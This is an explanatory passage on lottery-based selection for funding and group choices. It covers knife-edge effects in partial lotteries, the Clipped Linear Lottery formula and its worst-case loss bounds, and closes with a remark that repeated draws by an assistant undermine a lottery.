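As explained above, a lottery can't do better on average than following the best estimate. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) justify using one when funders can't say how likely their errors are and want to limit the damage in the worst case. Suppose a funder can support only one of two proposals and can't tell which is better. If it always picks the first, it is certain to miss the better one when the second is better. A coin toss has a 50 per cent chance of picking the better one, whichever it is. In the running example, the group would lose half a point on average by tossing a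 coin between A and B, according to the recorded ratings, and S3 would have an even chance of avoiding A.

Many lotteries have knife-edges too. A common design funds the top proposals, rejects the bottom ones and gives the rest an equal chance. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) describe a case with two grants and eight proposals. One proposal is certain to win, and two others have an even chance of the second grant. If a fourth proposal's score rises by one point, it enters the draw, and its chance jumps from zero to a third. Using reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, they found that changing one review by one point could shift a candidate's chance by more than 30 percentage points. The designs they tested included the one from their own 2025 paper.

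Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes each candidate's chance rise steadily with its score:

chance of i = w × score of i + b

Any result below 0 counts as 0, and any result above 1 counts as 1. The organiser chooses the slope w, then sets the constant b so that the chances add up to the number of places. If each point of total rating adds 10 percentage points in the running example, A has a 55 per cent chance, B has 45 per cent, and C, seven points behind A, has none. If S1 then raises her rating of B by two points, A and B swap chances. Under the sum of ratings, the same change would make B the certain winner instead of A.

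A gentler slope makes the lottery more stable but gives weaker options a better chance. According to Goldberg and colleagues' formula, the group's total loss from the lottery in this example is at most 1.7 points on average, whatever the five people's ratings are. They also prove that any equally smooth lottery has a worst-case loss of at least about 1.1 points.

A lottery settles a decision only if there is a single draw. When an assistant makes the draw, anyone who dislikes the result can ask it to draw again. Someone who wants B would get it at least once in three draws 83 per cent of the time, so the group should agree beforehand that the first result will stand.
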